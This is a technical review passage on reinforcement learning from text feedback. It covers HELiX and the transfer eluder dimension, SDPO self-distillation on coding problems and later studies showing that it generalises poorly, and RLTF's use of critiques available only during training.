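The lock learner keeps track of the codes that still fit the messages. Xu and colleagues generalise this idea from codes to hypotheses. A hypothesis $\eta$ is a description of the task that determines the reward and feedback for every action. For a film recommendation system, it might describe the user's taste. The agent can work out the reward $r_\eta(a)$ that each hypothesis predicts for an action $a$, but it doesn't know which hypothesis is true.

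At each step the agent takes an action and receives a message, but it does not see the reward, which is between 0 and 1. The basic theory leaves out any state that changes between steps, such as a robot's position in a room. A single action can still be large, such as a whole poem or a solution to a mathematics problem.

The agent checks hypotheses against messages with a verifier, a function $\ell(a, o, \eta)$ that returns 0 if hypothesis $\eta$ is consistent with receiving message $o$ after action $a$, and a penalty of up to 1 otherwise. Xu and colleagues compare the verifier to a unit test, because a hypothesis that passes may still be false. In one of their examples, a coin lands heads with probability 0, 0.1 or 0.5. The agent guesses heads and receives the message "match". The verifier rejects the hypothesis that the probability is 0 but accepts the other two.

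### The transfer eluder dimension

The transfer eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which each action's reward is still uncertain when the agent tries it. An action's reward is uncertain if two hypotheses fit all the earlier feedback but predict different rewards for that action.

Formally, an action $a$ is $\epsilon$-transfer dependent on earlier actions $a_1, \ldots, a_n$ if every pair of hypotheses $\eta, \eta'$ that satisfies

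$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\mathbb{E}_{O\sim f_{\eta'}(a_i)}\left[\ell(a_i,O,\eta)\right]-\ell^{\min}_{\eta'}(a_i)\right)\le\epsilon^2$$

also satisfies $|r_\eta(a)-r_{\eta'}(a)|\le\epsilon$. Here $f_{\eta'}(a_i)$ is the distribution of messages the agent would receive if $\eta'$ were true. The expectation is the average penalty that $\eta$ would get on those messages, and $\ell^{\min}_{\eta'}(a_i)$ is the lowest average penalty that any hypothesis could get. Subtracting it removes the penalty that comes from unavoidable noise. An action that is not dependent on the earlier ones is independent of them. The dimension, $\dim_{TE}(\mathcal{H},\ell,\epsilon)$, is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some $\epsilon' \ge \epsilon$, every action is $\epsilon'$-independent of those before it. $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of all hypotheses.

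The older eluder dimension, which Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy introduced in 2013, uses rewards on both sides of this comparison. The new version measures how well knowledge of the messages transfers to the rewards.

Suppose the lock's verifier returns 1 whenever a code contradicts a message. The right-or-wrong display then has a dimension of 9,999, since every untried code stays uncertain until only one is left. Marking all the wrong digits reduces the dimension to 33. This is still more than the ten tries a sensible learner needs, because the longest sequence searches slowly, changing one position at a time (0000, 1000, 2000 and so on).

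If each digit can only be 0 or 1, marking a digit wrong also reveals the right one. Xu and colleagues give this case a dimension of 1. The learner needs at most two tries to find a 20-digit binary code, compared with an average of more than 500,000 when the display shows only whether the whole code is right. Xi and colleagues saw a milder form of this effect in HomeGrid.

Xu and colleagues also calculate how the dimension grows for a chain of $L$ reasoning steps with $|\mathcal{S}|$ options at each step. If the learner finds out only whether the whole chain is correct, the dimension grows on the order of $|\mathcal{S}|^L$. Giving the position of the first error reduces this to $|\mathcal{S}|L$, correcting that error reduces it to $L$, and giving a full solution reduces it to a constant. With ten steps and 20 options, these expressions come to about ten trillion, 200, 10 and 1. The proofs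 for the two middle cases compare the same pair of hypotheses throughout the sequence of actions. The general definition allows a new pair for each action and, taken literally, would give larger numbers.

### Choosing the next action

Xu and colleagues' algorithm, HELiX, repeats three steps:

1. It discards every hypothesis whose average penalty exceeds the lowest average by more than a set tolerance.
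2. If one action is the best under all the remaining hypotheses, it takes that action.
3. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest reward that any remaining hypothesis predicts.

The last step is deliberately optimistic. The chosen action may be as good as predicted, and if it isn't, the feedback can help rule out the hypothesis behind the prediction. In the lock example, each remaining code would open the lock if it were correct, so the algorithm tries any code that fits all the messages so far. The check for agreement matters when a message names the best action without revealing any rewards. The best action is then the same under every remaining hypothesis, so further exploration would be useless.

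Regret measures how much reward the agent misses by not choosing the best action from the start. At the lock, each failed try adds 1 to the regret. Over $T$ steps, Xu and colleagues prove that the regret of HELiX is at most

$$\widetilde{O}\left(T^{3/4}\,(\log N)^{1/4}\,\sqrt{\dim_{TE}}\right)$$

where $N$ is roughly the number of hypotheses that the verifier can tell apart, and the symbol $\widetilde{O}$ leaves out constants and smaller logarithmic factors. Since $T$ has a power below 1, the average regret per step shrinks towards zero. Halving this average bound takes about 16 times as many steps. For some verifiers based on squared error, the power falls to 1/2 and four times as many steps are enough. A dimension 100 times smaller makes the bound ten times smaller.

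The bound describes long-run growth and can be very loose for small problems. For the lock that marks all wrong digits, the bound with its constants included stays above the worst possible regret until about 19 million tries, even though a sensible learner opens the lock within ten. A task can also have a large dimension and still be easy. When the feedback identifies the best action but the rewards are otherwise arbitrary, the dimension can be infinite, yet HELiX solves the task in one step.

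### Tests on Battleship and Minesweeper

In the experiments, Xu and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, to carry out the algorithm's steps. At each turn the model wrote three hypotheses, each with the best action under it, and then scored every action under every hypothesis. If one action scored highest under all three, the agent played it; otherwise, the agent played the action with the highest score overall. The model's weights stayed the same throughout.

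In Battleship, the agent had 20 turns to sink three hidden ships and learned whether each shot was a hit and the type of ship. In Minesweeper, it had 20 turns to uncover the safe squares and saw a partly revealed map after each move. HELiX collected more hidden reward in both games than an agent that wrote one line of reasoning and one action per turn. Its lead was especially large in Minesweeper, where the agent has to gather information before it can act safely. It also did better than a version of HELiX without the check for agreement.

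HELiX used 4.0 times as many tokens as the simpler agent in Battleship and 3.7 times as many in Minesweeper, so some of its improvement may come from extra computation. Both agents received the same messages, so the experiments compare two ways of using feedback. They don't test the theory's claim that learning from rich feedback can be exponentially faster than learning from reward.

### Is the feedback true?

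The theory allows for random errors in the feedback but not consistent ones. It requires the true hypothesis to have an expected penalty no higher than that of any other hypothesis. If the lock's display randomly marks digits wrongly one time in ten, the learner can repeat its tries and take the majority answer. But if the display always marks the correct third digit as wrong, the learner will rule out the real code. Xu and colleagues show that a small systematic error in the verifier adds to the regret bound a term that grows with every step, so the average regret may never reach zero.

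Programs come close to meeting this condition. A runtime error reliably records what happened when the program ran, although it may point to the line that crashed instead of the one that contains the mistake. BabyAI's messages about locked doors are true because the simulator's rules generate them. Feedback from a model that judges an agent's work is not guaranteed to be true, as Chowdhury and colleagues found with their robot arm.

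### Can the learner interpret it?

A message is useful only if the agent can recognise which hypotheses the message contradicts, includes the true hypothesis among those it considers, and knows which action follows from that hypothesis. For example, a learner that considers only three-digit codes will never open a lock whose code has a different length, however clear the display.

Xu and colleagues tested part of this by reading through ten games of Battleship. The true hypothesis was among the model's candidates at about 96% of steps. The theoretical algorithm never brings back a discarded hypothesis, so at this rate it would lose the true one in more than half of 20-turn games if the errors were independent. The language model can recover because it writes new hypotheses every turn. But Battleship has simple, familiar rules, and Xu and colleagues are uncertain how well current models can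 propose plausible hypotheses in general.

Whether a system meets this condition depends as much on the learner as on the message. In VirtualHome, the larger model came much closer to meeting it than the smaller one, and Zhang and colleagues' robot policy needed special training.

### Does it bear on the reward?

Feedback must also help the agent tell good actions from bad ones. Random text does not, and Xu and colleagues give it an infinite dimension. They call feedback discriminative if there is a constant $C_F$ such that, for the true hypothesis $\eta$, every other hypothesis $\eta'$ and every action $a$,

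$$|r_\eta(a)-r_{\eta'}(a)|^2 \le C_F\,\mathbb{E}_{o\sim f_\eta(a)}\left[\ell(a,o,\eta')-\ell^{\min}_\eta(a)\right]$$

If a false hypothesis predicts the wrong reward for an action, the message after that action must provide evidence against that hypothesis. When this holds across the hypotheses, the transfer eluder dimension (with the verifier's penalties scaled by $C_F$) is no larger than the ordinary eluder dimension for learning from rewards, so by this measure learning from the text is no harder than learning from the reward.

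That guarantee does not ensure faster learning. "At least one digit is wrong" is discriminative, because the learner can tell from it that the attempt failed, but it does not reduce the number of attempts needed. A message speeds up learning only if it rules out hypotheses that the reward would not.

Developers can meet this condition by including the result in the text, such as whether a program passed its tests. BabyAI's Rule Feedback alone does not meet it, because a message about a locked door doesn't show whether the agent has completed its mission. An expert's suggestion can help without revealing the reward, provided the learner knows the suggested action is the best one. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) applies the same theory to written critiques of a model's reasoning, and argues that they meet the condition because they contain strictly more information than a right-or-wrong reward. That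 argument holds only if the critique's verdict is correct.

Even when feedback meets all these conditions, the regret bound applies to an agent that eliminates hypotheses from a set. Training that updates a network's weights does not explicitly eliminate hypotheses, so a useful message can still have little effect on what the network learns. Code is promising for such training because running a program produces an accurate record of its errors, and language models can already read many error messages.

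## Learning from error messages in code: Self-Distillation Policy Optimization

When a program crashes, the computer usually prints the type of error, the line where it occurred and sometimes the input that caused it. GRPO reduces this to a reward of 0. Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which Hübotter and colleagues introduced in January 2026, adds the error message to the language model's input and trains the model on the resulting change in its predictions. It doesn't need a larger model, human labels or a separate model to score the answers. Later studies found that its early lead over GRPO in coding did not carry over to new problems, and that the method can make a model worse at mathematics.

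### Scoring the same answer twice

Distillation normally means training one model, the student, to reproduce the predictions of a stronger model, the teacher. In self-distillation the two are the same model, and the teacher's only advantage is some extra text in its input. Hübotter and colleagues call the model with this extra text the self-teacher. One round of SDPO works as follows:

1. The student receives a coding problem and writes several answers, eight in the main coding experiment.
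2. A program runs each answer against a set of tests and records what happened.
3. The training code builds a new input from the problem, the feedback and an instruction to solve the problem correctly.
4. With this input, the model computes the probability of every token in the answer it has already written. It does not write a new answer.
5. The training code compares these probabilities with the original ones, and changes the weights so that the model's predictions without feedback move towards its predictions with feedback.

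If another attempt at the same problem passed the tests, the self-teacher receives that attempt as a sample solution. Otherwise, it receives the error message. For a crash, this might be "ZeroDivisionError: division by zero" with a line number and the last input. For a wrong answer, the message lists the input, the program's output and the expected output. The self-teacher therefore uses error messages when every attempt in a group fails, a case where GRPO's gradient is zero.

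The fourth step takes fairly little time, because a model has to write an answer one token at a time but can score all the tokens of a finished answer at once. Hübotter and colleagues measured only a small increase in the time per training step. However, *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of self-distillation for mathematics, cites 20.6 seconds per step for a related method, compared with 11.2 for GRPO.

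Hübotter and colleagues also tried a simpler approach, in which the self-teacher writes corrected answers and the student learns to imitate the successful ones. This required twice as many generated answers per step and reached 42.7% on the coding test, compared with 48.8% for SDPO. SDPO corrects the answers the student actually writes, whereas imitation shows it good answers it might never have started to write.

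### The loss and a worked token

SDPO measures the gap between student and self-teacher with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions $p$ and $q$ over the same tokens, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p(i)\,\ln\frac{p(i)}{q(i)}$$

The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical, and large when $p$ gives high probability to tokens that $q$ considers unlikely. SDPO adds it up over all positions $t$ in the answer:

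$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\;\Big\|\;\mathrm{stopgrad}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,f,y_{<t})\big]\Big)$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $f$ is the feedback, $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before position $t$, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$. The "stopgrad" operator treats the self-teacher's predictions as constants during training. Without it, training could also reduce the loss by making the self-teacher ignore the feedback.

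The gradient of this loss has the same form as GRPO's, with a different advantage. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same number. SDPO gives each candidate token $v$ at each position its own:

$$A_t(v)=\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(v\mid x,f,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

The advantage is positive if the feedback makes the token more likely and negative if it makes the token less likely.

Hübotter and colleagues illustrate this with a request for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, answered with `list(range(1, n + 1))`. The feedback was "Don't include n." Python's `range` stops one short of its second number, so the only mistake is the `+ 1`. The feedback doesn't mention `range` or `+ 1`, yet when the model rescored its answer, the probabilities changed mainly at that point.

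Suppose the model has written `range(1, n` and its probabilities for the next token are as follows. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Next token | Probability without feedback | Probability with feedback | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| `+` | 0.60 | 0.02 | ln(0.02/0.60) ≈ −3.4 |
| `)` | 0.35 | 0.95 | ln(0.95/0.35) ≈ +1.0 |
| All others together | 0.05 | 0.03 | ln(0.03/0.05) ≈ −0.5 |

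The KL divergence at this position is the student's average advantage with the sign reversed, or about 1.7. The update moves probability from `+` to the closing bracket, so it trains the student toward the correction as well as away from the error, even though the student never wrote the corrected version. The probability of `return` is about the same with and without feedback, so the advantage there is close to zero and the update changes little. GRPO would have lowered the probability of both `return` and `+`.

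Storing the probability of every vocabulary token at every position would take a lot of memory. The training code therefore compares only the student's 20 to 100 most likely tokens at each position, depending on the experiment, and treats the rest as a single group.

### Results on LiveCodeBench

The main experiment used 131 competition problems released between February and May 2025, taken from LiveCodeBench, a collection of coding tasks. Each problem comes with a set of tests. Hübotter and colleagues used a random half of these tests to produce the feedback during training, then scored the model on the full set.

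On this test, SDPO scored 48.8% and GRPO 41.2%, as mentioned earlier. Qwen3-8B scored 27.9% before training, and each method trained it for 80 steps, or about 20,000 generated answers. SDPO matched GRPO's final score after about 5,000 answers. Two other recent methods that learn from the reward alone reached 40.1% and 41.2%, so GRPO was not an unusually weak baseline. Most of SDPO's lead came from medium and hard problems.

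Training on one task can damage a model's performance on others, but neither SDPO nor GRPO did much harm on tests of instruction following, open-ended requests and general knowledge. The model's average score on these tests fell from 43.5 to 42.4 with SDPO and to 41.8 with GRPO.

The model trained on the same 131 problems used for its final score. The experiment measures how quickly it learned to solve those problems and provides little evidence of how well it would solve new ones.

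### Richer information and finer credit

Both the information in the feedback and the separate advantage for each token helped SDPO beat GRPO. To separate the two effects, Hübotter and colleagues averaged all of SDPO's advantages within an answer into a single number. This version used the feedback but assigned credit as coarsely as GRPO, and it still beat GRPO by a clear margin. Giving an advantage to the most likely token at each position worked better, and giving one to each of the 100 most likely tokens worked best.

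Like the BabyAI agents that received numerical feedback, a model trained with SDPO learns from numbers, but nobody has to design them. The model derives thousands of them from one error message, using what it has already learned about code.

Another experiment varied the self-teacher's input. The table gives the self-teacher's accuracy when it wrote its own answers before training, and the student's accuracy within 60 training steps.

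| Feedback | Self-teacher before training | Student after training |
|---|---|---|
| Error message or failed tests | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| A successful attempt by the same model | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| Both kinds | 42.5% | 48.3% |
| Both kinds, plus the student's failed attempt | 39.3% | 44.5% |

With error messages alone, the student reached 39.9%, slightly below what GRPO reached in 80 steps. A large part of SDPO's lead therefore depends on the successful attempts. GRPO has those too, but it gets only a single number from each. Adding error messages to the successful attempts raised the student's score from 42.6% to 48.3%, which is the best estimate of what the messages contribute.

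The same addition barely changed the self-teacher's own accuracy, so that accuracy is a poor guide to how much a student can learn from the self-teacher. One likely reason is that the messages matter most on problems that no attempt has solved. The self-teacher rarely solves these, but it may still lower the probability of the step that failed.

Adding the failed attempt to the self-teacher's input made things worse. The self-teacher stayed close to that attempt, so its answer produced the same test output 30.0% of the time, up from 10.1%. The student's attempts also became less varied.

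### Searching for a first solution

SDPO can also work on a single problem that the model has never solved, because each failure still produces an error message. Hübotter and colleagues sampled 16 attempts at a problem from Qwen3-8B, updated the model's weights using the feedback, and repeated the process.

They tested this on nine very hard problems. The original model has less than a 3% chance of solving any given one in 64 independent attempts. One comparison method kept sampling from the original model. Another kept the feedback from earlier attempts in the prompt, as in a long conversation, and dropped the oldest messages once the prompt was full. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling and 35.6% for the conversation method.

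SDPO reached a 22% chance of success with about a third of the attempts that the other two methods needed. That threefold speedup applies at that one success rate. Averaged over the nine problems, SDPO needed 1,739 attempts, about 20% fewer than the 2,180 for repeated sampling. SDPO was faster on five of the problems and slower on four. These averages count a run without a solution as 2,750 attempts, so they understate the attempts needed, especially for methods that failed more often. The selection also left out any problem that none of the three methods solved.

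On one problem, only SDPO found a solution, and its first came after 321 attempts and about 20 updates. Before training, the self-teacher had an accuracy of zero on all nine problems. A single error message was never enough to fix the program, but making many small corrections sometimes worked.

### Weak models and unstable self-teachers

SDPO depends on the model's ability to work out from a message what went wrong. In the Qwen3 family, SDPO was only slightly better than GRPO on the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, and its lead was larger on bigger models. In the older Qwen2.5 family, SDPO beat GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter model but did worse on a 1.5-billion-parameter one.

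Even a capable model may struggle to find an error just by rescoring an answer. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) cites earlier evidence that locating a mistake in a chain of reasoning can require explicit reasoning. SDPO's self-teacher scores the tokens without first writing out any reasoning.

For weak models, Hübotter and colleagues tried a weighted average of the two advantages, with 90% of the weight on GRPO's and 10% on SDPO's. This worked clearly better than SDPO alone for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, where the self-teacher's judgements were less reliable, but slightly worse for stronger models.

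The self-teacher can also become unstable. It shares the student's weights, so every update to the student changes the target for the next one, and errors can feed on themselves. Hübotter and colleagues compared four ways of handling this on LiveCodeBench:

| Self-teacher | Best accuracy within 90 steps |
|---|---|
| Always uses the student's current weights | 36.1% |
| Keeps the initial weights | 48.8% |
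| Moves 1% of the way to the student's weights at each step | 49.3% |
| Mixes its initial predictions with the current ones | 50.6% |

Training with the unrestricted self-teacher eventually diverged, and even its best score was below GRPO's. The third option is an exponential moving average of the weights. The fourth, a trust region, averages the log-probabilities of the initial and current models, with the initial model counting for 99% of the average. Both beat the frozen self-teacher by less than two points, so most of the benefit came from preventing rapid change and only a little from letting the self-teacher improve.

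### When moving towards a better teacher lowers the reward

GRPO directly optimizes expected reward, whereas SDPO trains the student to match the self-teacher's predictions. This makes SDPO's updates biased with respect to reward, as Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) proves that this bias can matter even when the self-teacher performs better than the student.

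Their proof uses a choice between an excellent, a mediocre and a bad action. The table gives illustrative numbers for such a choice. Its last two columns show the student's probabilities after one small step towards the self-teacher, first with SDPO's KL divergence and then with Agrawal and colleagues' proposed alternative.

| Action | Reward | Student | Self-teacher | After KL step | After alternative step |
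|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Expected reward | | 0.40 | 0.505 | 0.38 | 0.41 |

The self-teacher gets a higher average reward than the student, but the KL step reduces the student's reward from 0.40 to 0.38. This step multiplies each of the student's probabilities by the ratio of self-teacher to student probability, raised to the power 0.1, and then rescales them to add up to 1. The ratio for the mediocre action is 1/60, so its probability falls steeply. The rescaling raises the probabilities of the other two actions, and the bad action gains more because the student already chose it three times as often as the excellent one. The same effect occurs in the `range` example, where the "all others" row has a negative advantage but the update makes those tokens more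 likely, because −0.5 is above the average of −1.7.

In this small example, the damage would be temporary if the self-teacher stayed fixed and the steps continued, because the student would eventually match it and earn 0.505. In practice, the self-teacher usually changes, and training stops long before the two match. The proof rules out a guarantee of improvement, but it doesn't show how often such damage occurs in real training.

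Agrawal and colleagues also object to how SDPO assigns credit over time. Suppose a program's first line commits it to the wrong algorithm, but the self-teacher's predictions differ from the student's only fifty tokens later. SDPO changes the later tokens but doesn't correct the first line for leading to them, because it treats the earlier part of the answer as given. The full gradient of the loss has an extra term that passes later disagreement back to earlier choices. In a two-step example, expected reward stays at 1/3 when training without this term and reaches 2/5 with it. Hübotter and colleagues had tried a version of the full gradient but saw no measurable gain.

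The proposed remedy, DistIL, builds on DAgger, a method from 2011 in which a learner acts for itself and an expert shows what it would have done in each situation the learner reaches. DistIL replaces the KL divergence with the cross-entropy

$$-\sum_v \pi_T(v\mid s_t)\,\ln\pi_\theta(v\mid s_t)$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $s_t$ is the problem plus the answer so far. The sum weights each token by the teacher's probability, where SDPO's divergence weights it by the student's. DistIL also keeps the term for later disagreement. A small, idealised step then moves the student's probabilities in a straight line towards the teacher's. If the step covers a fraction $\eta$ of the distance and the teacher's reward is higher by $\Delta$, the student's reward rises by about $\eta\Delta$. In the table, that is 0.1 × 0.105, or about 0.01. This guarantee assumes that the student's network can represent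 the change and that the situations it encounters stay the same during the step.

DistIL can estimate the cross-entropy from tokens the teacher writes, so it does not need the teacher's probabilities. The teacher could therefore be a person, or a commercial model that provides only its text.

On LiveCodeBench, DistIL solved 48.2% of the problems after 80 steps, compared with 46.7% for SDPO and 40.5% for GRPO. Its lead over SDPO was two problems out of 131. The lead was larger on science questions. After five hours of training, Qwen3-8B averaged 76.1% with DistIL and 73.0% with SDPO, and a model from the Olmo family averaged 71.9% with DistIL and 68.8% with SDPO. In a materials science test, DistIL did worse without the term for later disagreement, so the term seems to help, at least with this loss.

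Agrawal and colleagues then trained models on 738 mathematics problems, chosen because a small model had failed to solve them in 512 attempts. GRPO left the models unchanged. The other methods learned from worked solutions. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, the score of a model with 4 billion parameters rose from 50.3% to 55.3% with DistIL but fell to 49.6% with SDPO.

### Tests on unseen problems

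Neither of these coding scores measures how well a model solves new problems. Kim, Luo and colleagues pointed out in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (March 2026) that SDPO's training and evaluation had used the same 131 problems. In *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (October 2026), Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues split LiveCodeBench into two equal sets of problems, trained on one and tested on the other. The table shows the change in accuracy on the unseen problems after 200 steps, in percentage points.

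| Model | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 | −0.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +2.6 | −9.9 |

Each half contains only about 65 problems, so one problem is worth 1.5 points, and the two smaller losses could be noise. But the results are averages over four training runs, and GRPO improved all three models while SDPO improved none.

On Qwen3-8B, SDPO raised accuracy on the training problems by 23.1 points on the tests used in training and by 18.4 points on tests held back from training. The model had learned programs that solved those problems rather than simply memorising the tests, but it had not become better at writing programs for other problems. It also wrote fewer distinct solutions to each problem than a model trained with GRPO.

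SDPO did learn faster at first, and it was still ahead on the training problems after 80 steps, where the original comparison had stopped. On both Qwen3 models, GRPO overtook SDPO after about 160 steps, and by step 200 GRPO led by 50.9% to 48.9% on Qwen3-8B. On the Olmo model, SDPO stayed ahead. Learning a few problems quickly is still useful when those are the problems that need solving, as when searching for a first solution to a single hard task.

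The science results had a similar weakness. Adhinarta and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on one subject at a time, then tested it on the other subjects and on a tool-use task. Training on any of the four sciences with SDPO lowered accuracy on the other tasks by 7.1 to 16.6 points, while training with GRPO raised it by about one point. On new questions from the training subject, SDPO averaged 66.1%, close to GRPO's 67.0%.

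The study also checked for the bias that Agrawal and colleagues had described in theory. It compared the direction of each method's first update with the direction that would raise the reward on unseen problems. A similarity of 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite. On Qwen3-8B, GRPO's update scored +0.12 and SDPO's −0.17. On the Olmo model they scored +0.42 and +0.06, and on Qwen3-14B SDPO's score was indistinguishable from zero. SDPO's updates varied far less between runs than GRPO's, as its designers intended, but they consistently pointed in an unhelpful direction for new coding problems.

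DistIL's coding experiment followed SDPO's set-up, so its score on LiveCodeBench also leaves open how well the method generalises.

### Shorter answers and lost hesitation

On the science and tool-use tasks, models trained with SDPO gave answers that were on average 3.2 times shorter than those of models trained with GRPO. Hübotter and colleagues saw this as more efficient reasoning. By contrast, they described a GRPO answer to a chemistry question that contained "Wait" 25 times, repeated the same reasoning and was wrong.

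In mathematics, Kim and colleagues found that the hesitation can be useful. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on about 14,000 problems, with a correct solution in the self-teacher's input. The model's score on the 2024 AIME fell about 40% from its starting level, and its score on an easier competition fell about 15%. GRPO raised both scores slightly.

The cause seems to be how the model reasons when it is given the solution. On 100 problems, the untrained model wrote 13,054 tokens per answer and used about 182 expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "maybe". With the full solution in its input, it wrote 1,873 tokens and used about nine. A model that already has the solution has little need to check its work. A student trained to match it also learns to express less doubt, even though it has to work without the solution.

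Two further experiments support this explanation. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers it had written with the solution in view, and its AIME score fell from 54.8% to 20.2%. With 800 correct answers written without the solution, the score fell only to 51.0%. They also penalised expressions of doubt during ordinary GRPO training, which uses no self-teacher. Answers became shorter and accuracy dropped, though less than under SDPO.

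The number of training problems also mattered. With up to 128 mathematics problems, SDPO quickly reached high scores on the problems it practised, but with 512 it fell behind GRPO. The coding experiments used 131 problems, close to the number at which SDPO still did well. Moving the self-teacher 5% of the way towards the student at each step made the mathematics results worse than keeping it frozen, because each generation of overconfident answers became the target for the next. In the coding experiments, moving it 1% at each step had helped slightly.

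*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) describes another explanation for such failures. Each problem's self-teacher works from its own solution, but the student has no solution, so it can only learn an average of all the self-teachers.

Extra information in the teacher's input sometimes makes little difference. Adhinarta and colleagues examined On-Policy Self-Distillation, a close relative of SDPO that gives the teacher a worked solution. Qwen3-8B averaged 65.0% on three mathematics competitions when the teacher had the right solution, 65.1% when it had the solution to a different problem, and 65.3% when it had none. When the researchers tested the model without its usual long reasoning, it scored 33.1% if the teacher had the right solution and 44.6% if the teacher had none. Most of the improvement in that setting came from copying a teacher that did reason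 at length. To show that the content of error messages helps, an experiment would need the same control, replacing some messages with ones from unrelated programs.

Several proposed fixes limit how closely the student follows the self-teacher. *DemoPSD* (2026) adjusts training according to how much the two disagree, and keeps the model's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its predictions, 33–98% higher than SDPO does. It also describes RLSD, which uses self-distillation only to set the size of updates. However, higher entropy does not ensure more varied solutions, and Robert and Qader cite a self-distilled model that had higher entropy but less varied solutions than one trained with GRPO. Self-distillation raised its success rate on a single try from 71.9% to 73.4%, while its chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 tries fell from 83.6% to 78.5%.

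The self-teacher in the mathematics experiments was given solutions, which reveal much more than error messages do. Robert and Qader rank types of feedback by how much of the solution each presupposes, with the final answer as the riskiest and error messages as the safest, though they caution that the evidence only partly supports this order. In SDPO's coding runs, whenever a successful attempt was available, that attempt replaced the error message, so the poor results on unseen problems can't be blamed on error messages in particular.

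One experiment that Robert and Qader review suggests why narrower feedback might be safer. It compared a self-teacher that received the reference solution with one that received a critique, which repeated the student's correct steps word for word and rewrote only the wrong ones. Training with the critique scored 5.27 points higher than training with the solution and 16.11 points higher than GRPO. The reference solution changed the model's predictions throughout the answer, including at steps that were already right, while the critique changed them only at the wrong steps.

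## Critiques available in training but not in use: Reinforcement Learning from Text Feedback

A language model can often improve an answer after reading a critique of it, but most users see only the first answer and have no critique to offer. In February 2026, Song and colleagues proposed Reinforcement Learning from Text Feedback (RLTF) for this situation. A judge, usually a larger language model, comments on the learner's answers during training but not afterwards. The learner therefore has to internalise the feedback so that its first answers improve even when no critique is available.

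### Better revisions, same first answers

In each round of training, the learner receives a problem $x_0$ and writes an answer $y_0$. The judge writes a critique $c_0$. The training code combines the problem, the answer and the critique into a new prompt $x_1$, and the learner writes a revised answer $y_1$. Ordinary reinforcement learning on this exchange maximises the reward for both answers:

$$J_{\text{MultiTurn}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[R(x_0,y_0)+R(x_0,y_1)\right]$$

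Users care only about the first answer:

$$J_{\text{SingleTurn}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[R(x_0,y_0)\right]$$

A learner can become more accurate on revised answers by getting better at following critiques, without improving its first answers. This happened on Shortest Path, a puzzle about finding a route through a small grid. After GRPO training on both first and revised answers, the learner's accuracy was 0.836 on revised answers but 0.384 on first answers. Training on first answers alone, with no critiques, gave almost the same first-answer accuracy, 0.385. The way GRPO assigns credit here may be part of the reason. A first answer's score includes the reward for the revision that follows, so training can reinforce a wrong answer because the learner later fixed it.

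Practice at revising sometimes improves first answers too. On Binary Matrix, a task of finding the distance from each cell of a small grid to the nearest zero, training on both first and revised answers raised first-answer accuracy to 0.950, compared with 0.125 for training on first answers alone. Song and colleagues wanted a method that didn't depend on this improvement happening by itself.

### Training the first answer on the revision

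Their first method, RLTF-SD (for self-distillation), takes the revised answer and trains the learner to give it in response to the original problem. For each revised answer, it adds this update to the ordinary training on both answers:

$$A(y_1)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_1\mid x_0)$$

The learner writes $y_1$ after seeing the critique, but the update changes the probability of $y_1$ given $x_0$ alone. The advantage $A$ sets the direction and strength of this change, as in GRPO. RLTF-SD has the learner write a new answer, whereas SDPO only rescores the one the model has already written. The prompt includes an instruction to write a fresh solution without mentioning the critique or the earlier attempt. Otherwise the learner might learn to open its first answers with remarks about a critique that no user has seen.

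*Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) criticises this design as less direct. Each example needs an extra generated answer, and the learner trains on a response that the critique does not describe.

There is also a statistical difficulty. The revised answers are not typical of what the learner would write without the critique. The textbook correction, called importance weighting, multiplies each update by

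$$\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x_0)}{\pi(y_1\mid x_1)}$$

On problems from the 2024 AIME, the natural logarithms of these two probabilities differed by an average of 142 per answer, a factor of about 10⁶². A few answers would therefore dominate any weighted average. Training was unstable even when Song and colleagues capped the weights, so they left the correction out and accepted some bias to get steadier updates.

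### Why the baseline comes from first attempts

GRPO would calculate a revised answer's advantage by subtracting the average reward of all the revised answers in its group. This works badly when the critiques are good. If each revision succeeds with probability $p$, all $N$ revisions in a group earn the same reward with probability

$$p^N+(1-p)^N$$

With a success rate of 90% and groups of eight, about 43% of groups have identical rewards, and nearly all of these contain only successes. Every advantage in them is zero, so the learner gets no training signal from eight correct answers it could have copied.

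RLTF-SD subtracts the average reward of the first attempts instead:

$$A(y_1^i)=R(x_0,y_1^i)-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}R(x_0,y_0^j)$$

Suppose two of eight first attempts succeed and all eight revisions do. The baseline is 0.25, so each revision has an advantage of 0.75. The average advantage in a group equals the improvement from first attempts to revisions. As the first attempts catch up, this average shrinks, and training pushes the model less strongly to imitate the revisions.

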